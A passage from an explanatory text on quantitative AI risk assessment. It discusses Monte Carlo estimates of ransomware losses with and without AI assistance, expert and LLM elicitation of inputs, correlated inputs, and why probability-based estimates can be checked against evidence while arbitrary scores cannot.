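Multiplying the four gives 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's score also multiplies its inputs, but here every input has a true zero, so the product is meaningful.

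The inputs are very uncertain. For the step of breaking into the company's network, the most likely value is 60%, but the range is 25% to 90%. Murray and colleagues handle this with *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a value for every input from its range, multiplies the values and records the result. After 100,000 repetitions, the results show how likely each size of loss is, given the ranges.

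| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best models of autumn 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Models that solve even the hardest benchmark tasks considered | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom, and the two ranges overlap almost completely. The $102 million figure without AI comes from simple multiplication, so it is not directly comparable with the simulated results.

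A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced the inputs for this table by playing five different security experts. Nine human experts estimated the same scenario, and their estimates of the increase from AI were sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's. The two groups mostly agreed on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers. One human expert's figure for attacks with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value. Murray and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

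Part of the model was out of date by July 2026. One of its two measures of AI skill was Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The best models of autumn 2025 solved 55% of them. Anterola and colleagues reject Cybench as an indicator because models now solve about 93%.

### Inputs that move together

A simulation also needs assumptions about how the inputs are related. Suppose a year brings either 100 or 1,000 attacks, and each attack costs either £1,000 or £10,000, with even odds in both cases. If the two are independent, the average loss is 550 × £5,500, or about £3 million. If the same cause makes attacks both frequent and costly, the average is £5.05 million, although neither range has changed.

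The number of such links grows quickly, from ten pairs for five inputs to 45 for ten, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. Most current models assume independence, which they call "rarely justified". According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the same assumption can make FAIR, a common method for expressing cyber risk in money, understate the largest losses. Murray and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. They also take all the inputs in each run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high figures stay together.

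### Invented probabilities and invented scores

A sceptic can object that this only replaces invented scores with invented probabilities. Nobody has counted how often ransomware groups fail, because neither the criminals nor most of their victims disclose failed attacks. Murray and colleagues concede that no objective data connects a benchmark result to the success of real attacks. A board may also be more impressed by a figure like $103 million than by a score of 7 out of 10, even when the figure is no better founded.

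The objection is right about accuracy. An expert who knows nothing about an agent won't know more after switching from a rating to a percentage, and a range can be made up too. Some of the human experts gave wide ranges when they were far from the group's view, as one would hope, but others hardly widened theirs. Jackson and colleagues add that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on.

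But an estimate can be improved, because evidence can show that it is wrong. If someone puts the chance of a break-in at 60%, incident records or controlled tests could show that it is 20%. No test could show that "partial" autonomy is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, because nobody has defined what 0.5 refers to. Murray and colleagues checked their own figures this way. Their inputs imply that each group collects $2.1 million a year in ransom, or $210,000 for each of its ten members before costs, which seemed plausible for skilled criminals. They also argue that published numbers let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree". Two assessors with totals of 9 and 10 can also compare their ratings, but they can't find out who is closer to the truth.

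Some inputs also come from records. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses 202 actual damages awards from 2011 to 2020 to turn a benchmark result into an expected yearly bill for copyright claims. It presents the calculation as a demonstration and doesn't claim that probabilities cover every aspect of safety.

A very rough estimate can be enough for a decision if every value in its range leads to the same decision. Anterola and colleagues estimate that giving the public access to a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year to the world's losses from cybercrime. They chose many of the inputs as illustrations and ran no simulation. Their starting point, losses of $500 billion a year without AI, could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they leave out the help that AI gives defenders. Still, their estimate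 would have to be about 68 times too high for the true figure to fall below their benchmark of $1 billion, which they borrow from a California law on catastrophic risks. The comparison is loose because the law's figure applies to a single incident and theirs is a yearly total. Their conclusion about access for vetted customers is much weaker because it depends on guesses about how well the vetting works.

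The office can apply the same test to its systems. These ranges are invented:

| System | Probability of failure per year | Severity | Share not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (plant software) | 1% to 10% | £10 million to £300 million | 10% to 40% |
| B (claims agent) | 3% to 30% | £100,000 to £1 million | 40% to 80% |

With every input at the bottom of its range, the plant software's expected loss is still £10,000 a year, ten times the most that the playlist agent could lose in a single failure. The office can therefore rank those two without narrowing any range, as long as the playlist agent doesn't fail many times a year. The expected-loss ranges for the plant software and the claims agent overlap, since the plant software's could be as low as £10,000 and the claims agent's as high as £240,000. If each input's range covers the middle 90% of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the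 inputs are independent, the plant software has the higher expected loss in 96.5% of random draws, although the sum of the ratings ranked the claims agent first.

Such estimates take weeks or months. For the ransomware scenario alone, each human expert gave 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revised them after a discussion. An office with hundreds of proposals could run all of them through a decision tree and estimate losses only for those that reach the committee. Its estimates could be much simpler than those of Murray and colleagues, and it could stop refining them once the remaining uncertainty no longer affects the decision.
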